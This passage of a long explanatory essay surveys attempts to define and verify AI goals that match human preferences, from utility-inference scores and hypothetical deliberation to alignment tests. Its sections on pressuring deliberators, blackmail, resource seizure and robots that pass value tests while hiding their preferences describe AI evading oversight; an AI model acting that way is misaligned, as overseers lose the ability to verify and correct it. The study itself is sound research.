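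The critic also pointed out that a thermostat's switch looks the same whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner, so the thermostat's goal seems to depend on what is outside it. Ku thinks that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a brain refers to external things by reasoning about what causes those states.

The early version also ranked outcomes but not gambles. A reader asked how it would rank a middling outcome against an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the rankings would have to include gambles. The holiday example left them out too.

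Ku estimated that about 42 percent of the procedures had automated tests, mostly on simple cases. Code that requires an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test. Ku thought that the remaining errors would be minor and that only the measure of description length was uncomputable.

### Scoring candidate utility functions

Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), also called physicalist superimitation, starts from the programs that the bridge transform identifies in a universe. The AI looks for its precursors, which are roughly the agents without whom it would never have run. It then identifies its user among them, works out the user's utility function and pursues it.

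To find the utility function, the AI scores each candidate U by

2⁻ᵏ / P,

where k is the description length of U in bits. P is the probability that a random program, in control of the same choices, would do at least as well by U as the user does. Short programs are more likely than long ones. A candidate scores well if it is simple and the user is unusually good at achieving it.

Suppose that the function Ana's friends would recognize takes 50 bits, and that a random program has one chance in 2⁸⁰ of doing as well by it as she does. Its score is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 2⁸⁰, or 2³⁰. The degenerate functions do much worse:

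- A function that rewards exactly what Ana does may take a million bits. Only programs that behave just like her do as well, and their probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the score is about 1.
- A function that gives everything 0 takes almost no bits, but every program does equally well by it, so its score is also about 1.
- The opposite of the intended function takes about 50 bits, and nearly every program does better by it than Ana does, so the score is about 2⁻⁵⁰.

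This answers the argument about simplicity, because the score also measures competence. It doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorems, because it adds the normative assumption that people want the things they are unusually effective at bringing about.

That assumption can fail when people make systematic mistakes. Suppose Ana prefers coffee but mistakenly doesn't choose it on Fridays. Adding "except on Fridays" to a function that favours coffee takes, say, 8 bits, which divides its score by 256. If the exception makes Ana's behaviour more than 256 times as hard for a random program to match, the longer function scores higher, and the method treats her mistake as a preference.

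Side effects cause a similar problem. A random program in control of Ana's body would almost never manage to drive a car, so few programs would use up as much petrol as she does. "Use up petrol" is also a short goal, so it could get a high score even though she would rather not use any. The intended function has to score higher still, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

The comparison also depends on a person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Suppose Ana wants coffee, but someone has swapped the labels on the drinks machine without her knowing. She presses "coffee" and gets tea, so if we judge her goal by the outcome, she seems to want tea. To avoid this mistake, the method has to infer her beliefs along with her goals, but then more than one combination of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour.

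### Whether there is one function to find

A method that selects the best candidate utility function always returns one, even for a person whom none fits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most people are like this. They describe someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either option is better.

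This differs from being indifferent. If the two options were equal in value, a slightly higher income in the second country would make it the better choice, but many people still wouldn't prefer it. A utility function has to give one option a higher number than the other or give them equal numbers, so no utility function matches such a person exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

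One could settle for a function that agrees with the person wherever they have a preference. Many functions might meet that condition, some ranking the first country higher and others the second. An AI that maximized one of them might steer the person toward a country before they had formed a view.

Choice data can hide this problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests that people forced to choose between incomparable options may combine competing utilities using a weight that varies from one decision to the next. Suppose the democracy scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, and the other country scores 2 and 7. With equal weights, the democracy wins by 5.5 to 4.5. With a weight of 0.3 on freedom and 0.7 on security, it loses by the same margin. A survey that doesn't allow "I can't say" would record a definite preference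 each time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences as needed from their reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards and weighs those standards against one another as far as the situation allows before deciding. Most people will trade quality against price when buying groceries, so a utility function may describe them well in that setting. The critique is compatible with the success of Google Maps because it applies to a single function meant to cover everything a person cares about.

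Preferences also change. Some changes come from learning, and an AI could allow for them by asking what the person would want with better information. But people also adapt to oppressive surroundings, drift into new tastes, or practise an art in order to appreciate it, and in these cases neither the earlier nor the later preferences need be better informed. Combining the two into one utility function requires a weight for each period of the person's life, and the person's utilities at each time don't determine those weights.

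*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and argues that behaviour may not come from a utility function at all. On this theory, people complete patterns learned from their society, and acting rationally is one of those patterns. The paper argues that this is simpler than positing both a mechanism for maximizing utility and a utility function for each context. But in Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the theory is close to a planner that ignores rewards, which they showed is always among the simplest explanations. Simplicity would favour the theory whether or not people had preferences, so it needs other evidence.

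Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and agreed on by the people affected. A good assistant, for instance, would help someone think through the choice of country without pushing them either way. This avoids having to find a complete utility function for each person. But a proof would then need a specification of a good assistant in place of Pref(H), and a term such as "pushing" may be as hard to formalize as "preferring".

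### Combining many people

Suppose everyone does have a utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining them. If every person and the AI meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the AI prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone does, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. He argued separately for equal weights, on the ground that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being each person. Equal weights are meaningful only if the individual utilities are on a common scale.

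The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. If Ana wants to buy a machine because she thinks it makes coffee, and Ben wants to buy it because he thinks it makes tea, their agreement depends on at least one mistake. An AI that knew what the machine made would have little reason to respect that agreement.

Developers combine preferences without settling these questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that RLHF, when it draws on many people's choices, is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter's first choice gets two points and their second gets one. In the earlier example of a circular majority, coffee, tea and juice tie with three points each. But if the office stops offering juice, coffee beats tea by two points to one, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. Under this rule, the group's ranking of two drinks therefore depends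 on what else is available.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) considers decisions that affect how many people will exist. He draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which uses four conditions. Each condition seems reasonable, but the following example shows how they conflict. The numbers represent how well people's lives go, and any positive number means a life worth living.

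1. Some population in which everyone has a very good life is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Let the first be A, with everyone at 100.
2. Improving everyone's life and adding more people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse. So if the people in A rise to 101 and a huge crowd joins them at 1, the result, B, is at least as good as A.
3. If the crowd is large enough, a population of the same total size with everyone equal at 2 is at least as good as B. Call this equal population C.
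4. If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with better lives is better. So D, with everyone at 3, is better than C.

Going from A to B to C to D never makes things worse, and the last step makes them better, so D is better than A. But lives at 3 are barely worth living, so by the first condition A is at least as good as D. No utility function or complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

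Eckersley points out that training an AI on human judgements doesn't avoid the problem. Any complete ranking it produces must violate at least one condition, whether or not the designers know which. Some philosophers do reject a condition, accepting that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better than A. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much about it.

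He prefers to give the AI an uncertain goal, and he proves how uncertain that goal must be. One way is to leave some comparisons undecided. At least two must be undecided, because if only one were, the other three would settle it by transitivity. Another way is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. This means that one of the conditions has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated. With a cycle of n conditions, that minimum is 1/n.

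These results are sound, but they don't tell an AI what to do when it can't tell which option is better. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better option, among other responses, and concedes that none is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their goals will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

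The uncertainty also has to affect how the AI makes decisions. If the AI gives probabilities to several utility functions, puts them on a common scale and maximizes their average, it is still maximizing a single utility function. That function ranks all populations completely, so it violates at least one of the four conditions.

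## Defining preferences by hypothetical deliberation

Inferring Ana's utility function from what she does requires a theory of her mistakes. Researchers could instead define Pref(H) as whatever Ana would finally conclude if she had centuries to think, could consult any book or computer, and could change her mind as often as she liked. She would then decide for herself whether her tea on Fridays was a slip. Christiano uses a definition of this kind in *Indirect decision theory*, where U(w) is how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

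This approach still assumes that an AI should pursue what people would conclude after long reflection. That assumption is normative, so no record of their behaviour could establish it. But people often accept something similar on a small scale, such as when they sleep on an important decision.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an earlier, informal version of this idea. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. For humanity as a whole, an AI would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are, not just on a majority, so a weak and confused preference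 of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 percent. Yudkowsky describes the procedure as "something complicated", so the paper contains no formula to prove a theorem about.

### A person, a computer and a number

Christiano's 2012 proposal defines a utility function, U, as the output of a hypothetical interaction between a person and a computer. The person is represented by H, a mathematical model that researchers would obtain by fitting a program to brain data. The computer, T, has unlimited memory and speed. Either the definition of a Turing machine or an exact specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory could serve as T. H reads what T displays and types commands, and T carries them out, however long they take. Eventually the process outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is the value of U.

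The AI only needs beliefs about what the process would output, just as it can have beliefs about a distant digit of π, so nobody has to build T or run H. The AI could therefore start with this goal on modest hardware.

Although U is a fixed number with no input, the AI's actions matter because the deliberators can take them into account. With unlimited computing power, they can simulate worlds like ours, watch what the AI does there, and output 0.9 if it treats people well or 0.1 if it harms them. The AI's decision is the output of a program, so it will be the same in an exact simulation as in reality. An AI that understands this can raise U by behaving well. One reader compared this to a trade in which the AI behaves well in our world, which the deliberators care about but can't control, and in return they output a higher number, which is all the AI cares about.

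Pref(H) is a ranking of lotteries, so a single number can't be compared with it directly. The definition could instead require the person to output a function that scores every outcome. Ranking lotteries by the expected value of such a function meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, even if the person began with incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between political freedom and material security would have to settle that comparison or write a program that does.

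Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, and said that nobody would want to run an AI with the values it describes. But since the goal was precise, critics could make precise objections to it. He delegated the philosophy because he thought people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding it and leave the rest to somebody with more time.

### A chain of days

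QACI reaches a similar result with much shorter periods of thought, because Ana spends only a day on each file. Write a(q) for the answer she would have given if the file had been q. The first question, q₀, might be "What utility function represents human values?" Each answer then becomes the next day's question:

q₁ = a(q₀), q₂ = a(q₁), q₃ = a(q₂), and so on.

The chain stops at the first answer that begins with an agreed phrase, and the rest of that answer is a goal written in formal mathematics. The AI never has to interpret English, because only Ana reads the questions. A century of thought takes 36,500 links.

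Ana is only a day older at the end of each link, so she can't go mad from decades of confinement. But she remembers nothing of the other days except what is in the file, and she can't use an idea that takes more than a day to learn. The file can include software that earlier versions of her wrote, which helps. Leake also considered branching arrangements, in which fifty chains start from different prompts and a final one combines their results. Other versions have several people who can message each other.

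A chain can fail in ways that a continuous deliberation can't. Suppose Ana receives a file that reads "Still thinking, carry on" and passes it on unchanged. If each question has only one answer, every later day will be identical. Numbering the days would prevent this loop. Errors also accumulate. If each link independently has one chance in 100,000 of ruining the file, a chain of 36,500 links has about a 31 percent chance of failing. Parallel chains would help with such accidents, but not with a mistake that Ana makes in all of them.

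### What a proof would cover

We can easily prove that such a goal is well defined. Let U be the number that H and T output, if they ever output a number between 0 and 1, and let U be 0 otherwise. Exactly one of those cases holds, so U has exactly one value. If a definition calls for a function instead of a number, we can likewise default to the function that scores every outcome 0 if there is no valid output.

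The proof doesn't show which case holds. If the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, U is 0 whatever the AI does, and the AI has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. T could interrupt programs after, say, a million years, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long ones eventually. A reader proposed adding an instruction to T that reveals whether a program will ever finish. No real computer could have this instruction, but T can because it exists only as a definition. Although the instruction would work for ordinary programs, Turing's argument shows that it can't work for every program that uses the instruction itself, so some risk of an endless program remains.

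Since H is a program, its conclusion is a mathematical fact, which a proof could in principle establish if the process finishes, though the proof might be as long as the deliberation. The proof wouldn't show that the real Ana would conclude the same thing, or that her conclusion would be good. Those are predictions about a person in conditions that nobody has observed.

Christiano nevertheless thought his method had an advantage over inferring a utility function directly, because it requires no theory of how people reason or bargain, only predictions of what will happen as they reflect. A committee that hasn't found a good compromise could continue its discussions in the hypothetical deliberation. A critic of direct inference added that researchers can test short-term predictions of what people will do, but may get no feedback showing that a method for extracting someone's values is wrong.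 This helps Christiano's definition only a little, because the definition relies on predictions about centuries of thought.

In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one commenter liked Christiano's proposal because it is more agnostic than Ku's about metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are, and leaves such questions to the deliberators. A critic pointed out that the designers still have to choose whose brain to model, the starting age, the surroundings and the length of the process, and that each choice could affect the result. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But people's capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of why they care about others.

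The choice of who deliberates could matter most. Members of Orthogonal acknowledged that if the people answering QACI's questions wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, an AI following QACI would make diamonds.

### Alone with an unlimited computer

One reader imagined being kidnapped, shut in a box and ordered to spend a lifetime on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulated prisoner would feel the same. Adding entertainment could distract the person or change their values. Ending the simulation as soon as they answered could make them think mainly about their own death.

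Christiano replied that the person wouldn't be stuck in a bare box, because they could use T to build a pleasant place to live and then create companions by copying themselves or reconstructing people from simulations of worlds like Earth. Yudkowsky had also written that a model of humanity's wishes shouldn't be based on people who decide "alone in a padded cell".

Christiano's deliberator starts alone, and a critic argued that creating and organizing a society while keeping one's own values from drifting is far too much for one person. Searching through simulated worlds to find Earth might also mean running worlds full of suffering, which a decent person would refuse to do. Starting with a group would remove part of the difficulty, but the designers would then have to choose the group and model all of its members.

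Being in the hypothetical situation may itself change some of the deliberators' values. Christiano conceded that someone who found an apparently infinite computer would realize they were hypothetical, and might then change their view of how much hypothetical people matter. Another critic noted that if people's real values are partly selfish, the deliberators might direct the AI to serve their own interests instead of those of the living humans who wrote the definition.

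Unlimited computing power also makes self-stimulation easy. The person might begin by creating an attractive companion, end up doing nothing but enjoying themselves, and never answer the original question. A deadline would force an answer, though perhaps a careless one. Ana in the basic version of QACI has one day and an ordinary computer, so she faces much less temptation. Leake's suggestion of giving her access to a computer that can run very demanding programs would restore some of that temptation. The reader who raised this problem proposed testing people under favourable conditions. This could expose the worst designs, but a person who behaves sensibly for a month with a powerful computer could still change over a century.

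Early choices may have large effects too. If Ana's first companion is a poet, she may develop different ideals than if it is an economist, and those ideals will influence whom she creates next. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and wanted the AI to leave options open wherever spread is high. Christiano's definition has no such provision and gives exactly one answer, even if a slightly different beginning would have reversed it.

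Designers could define a thousand deliberations with slightly different beginnings and use only the conclusions on which nearly all of them agree. This would remove some accidental results, but not a bias common to all the deliberations. The best values may stand out so clearly that almost anyone would find them, given enough time. If so, the starting point matters little, but the only evidence for this comes from the much shorter deliberations of real people.

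Today's Ana might also not accept what a distant version of her wants. Yudkowsky calls this "distance" and gives the example of future selves who, for reasons we can't understand, will probably value cheesecake enormously. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A utility function doesn't make this distinction by itself. If the final deliberators give cheesecake a huge score, an AI that maximizes the function will produce as much as it can.

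### Pressure on the deliberators

An AI that can change its score by influencing simulations of itself might also try to influence the people who decide the score. In Christiano's proposal, for example, it could adopt a policy of giving the deliberators very little help, and only if they agree to output 1. If they simulate the AI and discover this policy, they may agree because they would otherwise get no help.

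One proposed safeguard is that the deliberation takes no input from the AI and the deliberators avoid simulating it until they know how to do so safely. Christiano preferred to let the deliberators decide whether to simulate the AI, partly because they could use a simulation to guide it in detail, and could even encourage it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. If the output is a single number, they can't reward good behaviour without predicting the AI's behaviour at some point. A function over outcomes is safer in this respect because they could produce it without ever examining the AI.

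The deliberators could still simulate other dangerous agents. The LessWrong post *an argument against indirect normativity* announced a new objection. Christiano had discussed it with the post's author and agreed that it was serious. The post withheld the details because they involved "basilisks", ideas that supposedly harm people who think about them, such as a hypothetical AI that threatens anyone who imagines it. Yudkowsky replied that blackmail could let a distant attacker control many kinds of AI, including ones with directly specified goals, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an agent immune to blackmail.

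Another participant argued that the deliberators can notice any danger that people can notice today, and can refuse to bargain until they understand it. This is a good reason not to list every danger in the definition. But the first deliberator is no wiser than the person H is based on, and may make an irreversible mistake before noticing the danger.

### Acting before the answer is known

When the AI starts, it doesn't know most of what U implies. Critics worried that it might convert everything within reach, including the people whose preferences it was supposed to serve, into computers to find out. One of them coined the term "eventually Friendly" for an AI that has the right goal but may do great damage before learning what that goal is.

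A defender answered that if the AI can work out that seizing control of the world would raise U, it can probably also work out that it should do so without hurting anyone. But the second conclusion is harder to reach, because it requires information about human beings. The AI can decide to seize computing power and raw materials while knowing nothing about U, since they are useful for almost any goal.

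Christiano thought the AI would have that information. If it can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will know to avoid whatever people suspect U would count as bad, such as torture. A critic tested this claim by changing the definition without changing U.

### The hash objection

In the earlier example of Rabin's cipher, the number 10 is also the smallest whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Anyone can find this number by trial and error. If 77 is replaced by the product of two secret 500-digit primes, there is no known practical way to recover the number on an ordinary computer. The description still specifies exactly one number, and a goal that depends on that number is the same whichever description it uses.

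A cryptographic hash function similarly turns a file into a string that is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. In Christiano's definition, the brain data D determine H, and H and T together determine U. The critic proposed replacing D with its hash and adding an instruction to search all files of the right length for one with that hash. The search finds D, and every later step is unchanged, so U is the same number as before.

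The hash has to be long enough for this to work. Suppose D has a million bits and the hash has 256, a common length. About 2⁹⁹⁹⁷⁴⁴ files of D's length would then share each hash, and the search would almost certainly return the wrong one. If the hash is instead 100 bits longer than D, and the hash function behaves like a random one, the chance that any other file of D's length shares D's hash is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

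An AI with unlimited computing power would act identically under both definitions, but for any real AI the two are very different. The researchers who scanned Ana's brain know that U depends on her, and that she is horrified by torture. The AI has a string that looks random. From the formula alone, it has no more reason to think that U penalizes torture than that U rewards it, although it can still conclude that a larger computer might help.

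The critic suspected that the original definition was nearly as opaque. To infer Ana's opinion of torture from raw brain data, an AI would need a working model of her brain, which it might be unable to build with limited hardware. Christiano had suggested that the AI could use the methods people use to predict one another, or simply ask. The critic replied that using those methods already requires a usable model of a human, and that nobody could formalize a question about torture.

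That reply is much weaker now than it was in 2012, because language models can discuss in plain English what people would object to. The AI still needs a reason to connect those objections with U. It could discover that researchers made the hash from a scan of Ana's brain, and conclude that what she says is evidence about what H would say. People often make this kind of inference, as when they treat a calculator's display as evidence that 17 × 23 is 391. But an AI that draws its conclusions only from the formula can't use physical evidence this way, and one that reasons with the universal prior might conclude that it lives in a simulation whose makers planted the evidence.

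People can also have a goal without knowing what it implies. According to *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a person's morality is a compact specification, not a list of verdicts. A small computing machine can likewise determine an output of about 4.64 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones, which is too long to write down. In the article's example, Bob might draw the wrong conclusion about abortion from his own morality because he is mistaken about what a fetus can perceive. But he doesn't need a long calculation to know that he opposes torture. An AI that has only the hashed definition lacks even easy verdicts like this one.

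A proof that the two definitions give the same U would therefore be correct, but it wouldn't make them equally safe to use. This limits Leake's argument that the merits of a formal goal don't depend on which AI pursues it. The argument concerns an ideal maximizer, and the hashed goal could lead one to a good outcome while giving no usable guidance to any AI that people can build.

Christiano later raised a similar basic concern about his 2012 definition, that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract goal. He worked on a newer version that relies on questions the AI should find easier. In it, people in the real world, under the AI's protection, say what they want their future to be like and can delegate further decisions to their future selves. The AI chooses among possible futures by predicting what the people in them would say. Ideally, none of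 these people would be in a situation so strange that they think they are hypothetical.

One critic doubted that the predictions would be easy, since a long series of delegations could end with a person in a world the AI considered very unlikely. Christiano saw another difficulty, which he didn't know how to solve. Someone in a possible future might realize that the AI had made a serious mistake long ago but keep quiet, because if they reported it, the AI would choose a different future and they would never exist.

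## Testing for a match, and how close it must be

None of these definitions comes with a proof that it matches what people want, but people trust many things without one. For example, a driving examiner watches a candidate for half an hour and issues a licence that lasts for decades, assuming the candidate will keep driving in much the same way.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a similar "driver's test" for robots. They wanted one short list of questions that would show whether any given robot's values match a particular person's.

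Their definition of a match concerns how well the robot does by that person's standards. Suppose Ana's reward function R scores every state of the world. Starting from a state s, the best possible behaviour would earn a total reward of V*(s) on average, and the robot's behaviour earns V(s), where later rewards count for less. The robot is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

in every state s, and exactly aligned if this holds for ε = 0. An exactly aligned robot can still disagree with Ana about which of two bad options is worse, as long as it always picks one of her best. The definition is therefore less demanding than the theorem that U matches Pref(H), and it applies to one environment at a time.

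### Three questions for an office robot

Most of the tests assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share. Suppose an office robot's features are the cups of coffee it delivers and the drinks it spills. Ana gives a cup a weight of 1 and a spill a weight of −2.4. The robot's weights, w₁ for a cup and w₂ for a spill, are unknown. The robot faces three kinds of decision, and Ana asks what it prefers in each:

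| Choice | Ana's answer | What the same answer implies about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one cup with no spill, or stay put | Deliver (worth 1) | w₁ > 0 |
| Deliver two cups with one spill, or stay put | Stay put (delivering is worth −0.4) | 2w₁ + w₂ < 0 |
| Deliver three cups with one spill, or stay put | Deliver (worth 0.6) | 3w₁ + w₂ > 0 |

We can plot each possible pair of weights as a point on a sheet of paper, with w₁ running across and w₂ running up. Each answer gives a straight line through the origin and rules out the half of the sheet on one side of it. After three answers, the remaining points form a wedge in which a spill outweighs two cups but not three. Any robot whose weights lie in the wedge makes Ana's choice in all three decisions, so it is exactly aligned in this office. Weights of 10 and −24 also pass, as they should, because they express the same preferences as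 Ana's.

The question about one cup is unnecessary, because if 3w₁ + w₂ is positive and 2w₁ + w₂ is negative, their difference, w₁, must be positive. Brown and colleagues remove such redundant questions automatically. They tried the method on gridworlds, which are small maps where a robot moves from square to square. On one map, reaching the goal was worth 50, an ordinary square −1 and a water square −50. Two questions about pairs of routes were enough to certify any robot that met their assumptions.

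The inequalities must be strict, as in the earlier condition on U_H and U_A. Otherwise a robot with both weights at 0 would pass, even though it might do anything.

With more features, each answer cuts a space that has one dimension per feature. If the robot can report its reward for individual states, k well-chosen reports are enough to recover the weights of k features.

### Certifying infinitely many environments

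The three questions certify the office robot only for three decisions. Suppose the office buys a bigger tray, so the robot can deliver five cups with two spills. This is worth 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 to Ana, so she wants the delivery. A robot with weights of 1 and −2.9 passed the test but now stays put.

Brown and colleagues proved that a single test can cover infinitely many environments. If a robot passes the test in two specially built environments, it is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and human reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ. The test doesn't require features. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for finding utilities, it compares each state with a gamble between the best state and the worst.

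In the holiday example, the traveller's utility for Rome was 0.7. Suppose we allow an error of 0.05. In one test environment, a robot in Rome can stay or accept a 65 percent chance of Paris and a 35 percent chance of the village. In the other, the chance of Paris is 75 percent. A robot that stays in the first environment and gambles in the second has a utility for Rome between 0.65 and 0.75. Each environment offers this kind of choice in every state, so two environments are enough.

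Even with only two environments, the tester needs to know what the robot would do in every state of each one, so a world with a million states requires about two million answers. The tester also has to be able to build the environments. In reality the worst state may be a catastrophe, in which case the tester would have to describe the gambles to the robot instead and rely on what it reports. The proof also works only if the robot prefers some states to others, since a completely indifferent robot could make all the right choices by chance.

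### Features, honesty and self-knowledge

Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. Suppose the office robot's utility function also includes a third feature, the number of people it scalds. None of the three questions involves scalding, so the robot passes with any weight on that feature, including a large positive one. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as the outputs of a neural network, and that some robots can detect when their features don't explain a person's instructions and ask for new ones. This is a good defence of using weighted sums, but it helps less with a feature nobody has thought of, because the robot has nothing to detect in a test where nobody is scalded.

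The proofs also assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always acts optimally for some reward function, and that its answers truthfully reflect that function. They need some assumption of this kind because behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward. But a robot that recognizes the test could answer as Ana would and then act on its own preferences.

If the tester can't assume the robot is rational, they can only watch what it does. Brown and colleagues proved that in this case no finite number of observations can establish that the robot is exactly aligned. A robot that deliberately spills coffee on one trip in a thousand would pass a test of 100 trips about 90 percent of the time. A longer test lowers this probability but never brings it to zero.

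The theorems also require the person to know their own reward function, which assumes most of what a proof about Pref(H) is meant to establish. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which the person only compares pairs of options and a program estimates the reward function from the answers.

The first experiments involved people who knew their rewards exactly. In random gridworlds, tests that queried robots' weights, or their preferences between routes, caught every misaligned robot. The best test based only on observed actions was nearly as accurate but occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

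In a driving simulator, a simulated person with a hidden reward function compared pairs of routes. The best tests correctly classified every car by whether it agreed with the hidden function on a collection of more than 1,000 questions, and one of them used only six of the person's 100 answers. In a pilot study based on the researchers' own preferences, accuracy fell to 72 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers counted a car as aligned if the route it ranked highest looked reasonable. They admit this is unjustified, because it ignores situations that sensible driving rarely reaches.

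Current tests of AI agents are much broader, but they don't certify anything. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests agents on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, covering 332 dimensions of value, and has recorded more than 60,000 runs from 14 models. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any finite test of behaviour shows only how a system acts within the tested range, without a further assumption linking that to its behaviour elsewhere.

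Learning theory studies assumptions of this kind. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner sees random examples, and theorems give the number it needs to achieve, with high probability, a low error on new examples from the same source. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to whole requirements, each with its own measure of loss, source of examples and limit on acceptable loss. It examines how many requirements a learner must see to do well on the others in the same family.

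Such a guarantee could be statistical. If a system violates more than 5 percent of the requirements in a family, it has less than a 1 percent chance of passing all 90 requirements in a random sample. As *Alignment via Generalization* acknowledges, the result still depends on whether the family represents what people want. The calculation also treats the remaining failures as rare accidents, but an AI that maximizes a flawed function doesn't encounter the flaws at random, because it looks for the highest score and a flaw may produce that score.

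### Close everywhere, or close almost everywhere

Suppose an AI's utility function Û differs from the true function U by at most δ for every outcome. Let x be the outcome the AI chooses and x* the one that is really best. Then

U(x) ≥ Û(x) − δ ≥ Û(x*) − δ ≥ U(x*) − 2δ.

The middle step holds because the AI prefers x to x*. The AI therefore loses at most 2δ, however powerful it is. Brown and colleagues use the same argument for rewards that add up over time. With discount factor γ, the total loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). If δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 1, out of a maximum total of 10.

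A proof that a utility function approximately matches human preferences would be valuable, but only if the error is small for every outcome, including outcomes that nobody has tested.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show what can happen if the match holds only almost everywhere. They imagine an AI in charge of two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving:

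| Switches | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The two functions agree on three of the four outcomes, but the AI still causes the crash. With 20 switches, there are about a million settings, so a function with one such error would agree with people on 99.9999 percent of them. Testing 10,000 random settings would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding the error, but a maximizer would choose the setting where it occurs.

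Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, any test that tolerates even one disagreement can pass a function that leads to the worst outcome. If people give some outcomes the maximum score of 1, the AI's function must be wrong about all of those and one more before it guarantees disaster. (This assumes that people distinguish at least three levels of value.) Rating many outcomes as perfect therefore gives some protection, but an AI whose function gives a crash and a perfect outcome the same top score might still choose the crash.

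The results are worse in a continuous world. However strict the test, some function can pass it and still have its highest value at the worst point, on a spike so thin that random sampling almost always misses it. But Cross and colleagues show only that such functions exist. They consider the one in their proof unnatural and don't estimate how often training would produce anything similar.

A small error everywhere can also do more harm than the 2δ bound seems to allow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a function that is correct except that it gives a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose a robot earns 1,000 for serving a banquet but can do so only once every 100 steps, so it averages 10 per step. It has to go to the kitchen before it can serve. If its function also gives 50 for each step spent in the kitchen, the robot will stay there and never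 serve a banquet.

The error is only 5 percent of the largest reward. The bound allows a loss of up to 100 per step, and the actual loss is 10, but that is all the robot could have gained. So an acceptable δ must be small relative to what the AI can realistically gain, not just relative to the range of the utility function.

### Leaving something out

A utility function may also be wrong because it omits a whole category of things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about. People's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI receives a function that counts only some of the attributes.

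They prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the utility function is at its minimum. If one were higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the function includes, which would increase its score.

The result needn't be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable. Suppose a video website has two attributes, advertising revenue x and the well-being of its users y, and their sum x + y is what people care about. The best well-being the site can achieve at a given revenue is 20 − x²/8. The AI's function counts only revenue:

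| Revenue | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 |
| 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 40 | −180 | −140 |

At first the AI does some good, because it can raise revenue a little with almost no loss of well-being. The total then falls for as long as well-being can keep falling. If users leave once their well-being drops to 12, the AI stops at a total of 20 and has done no lasting harm. If well-being can fall to −180, the total ends at −140.

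Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives general conditions for disaster. Let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the available resources allow the state s. One condition is that the set of states with

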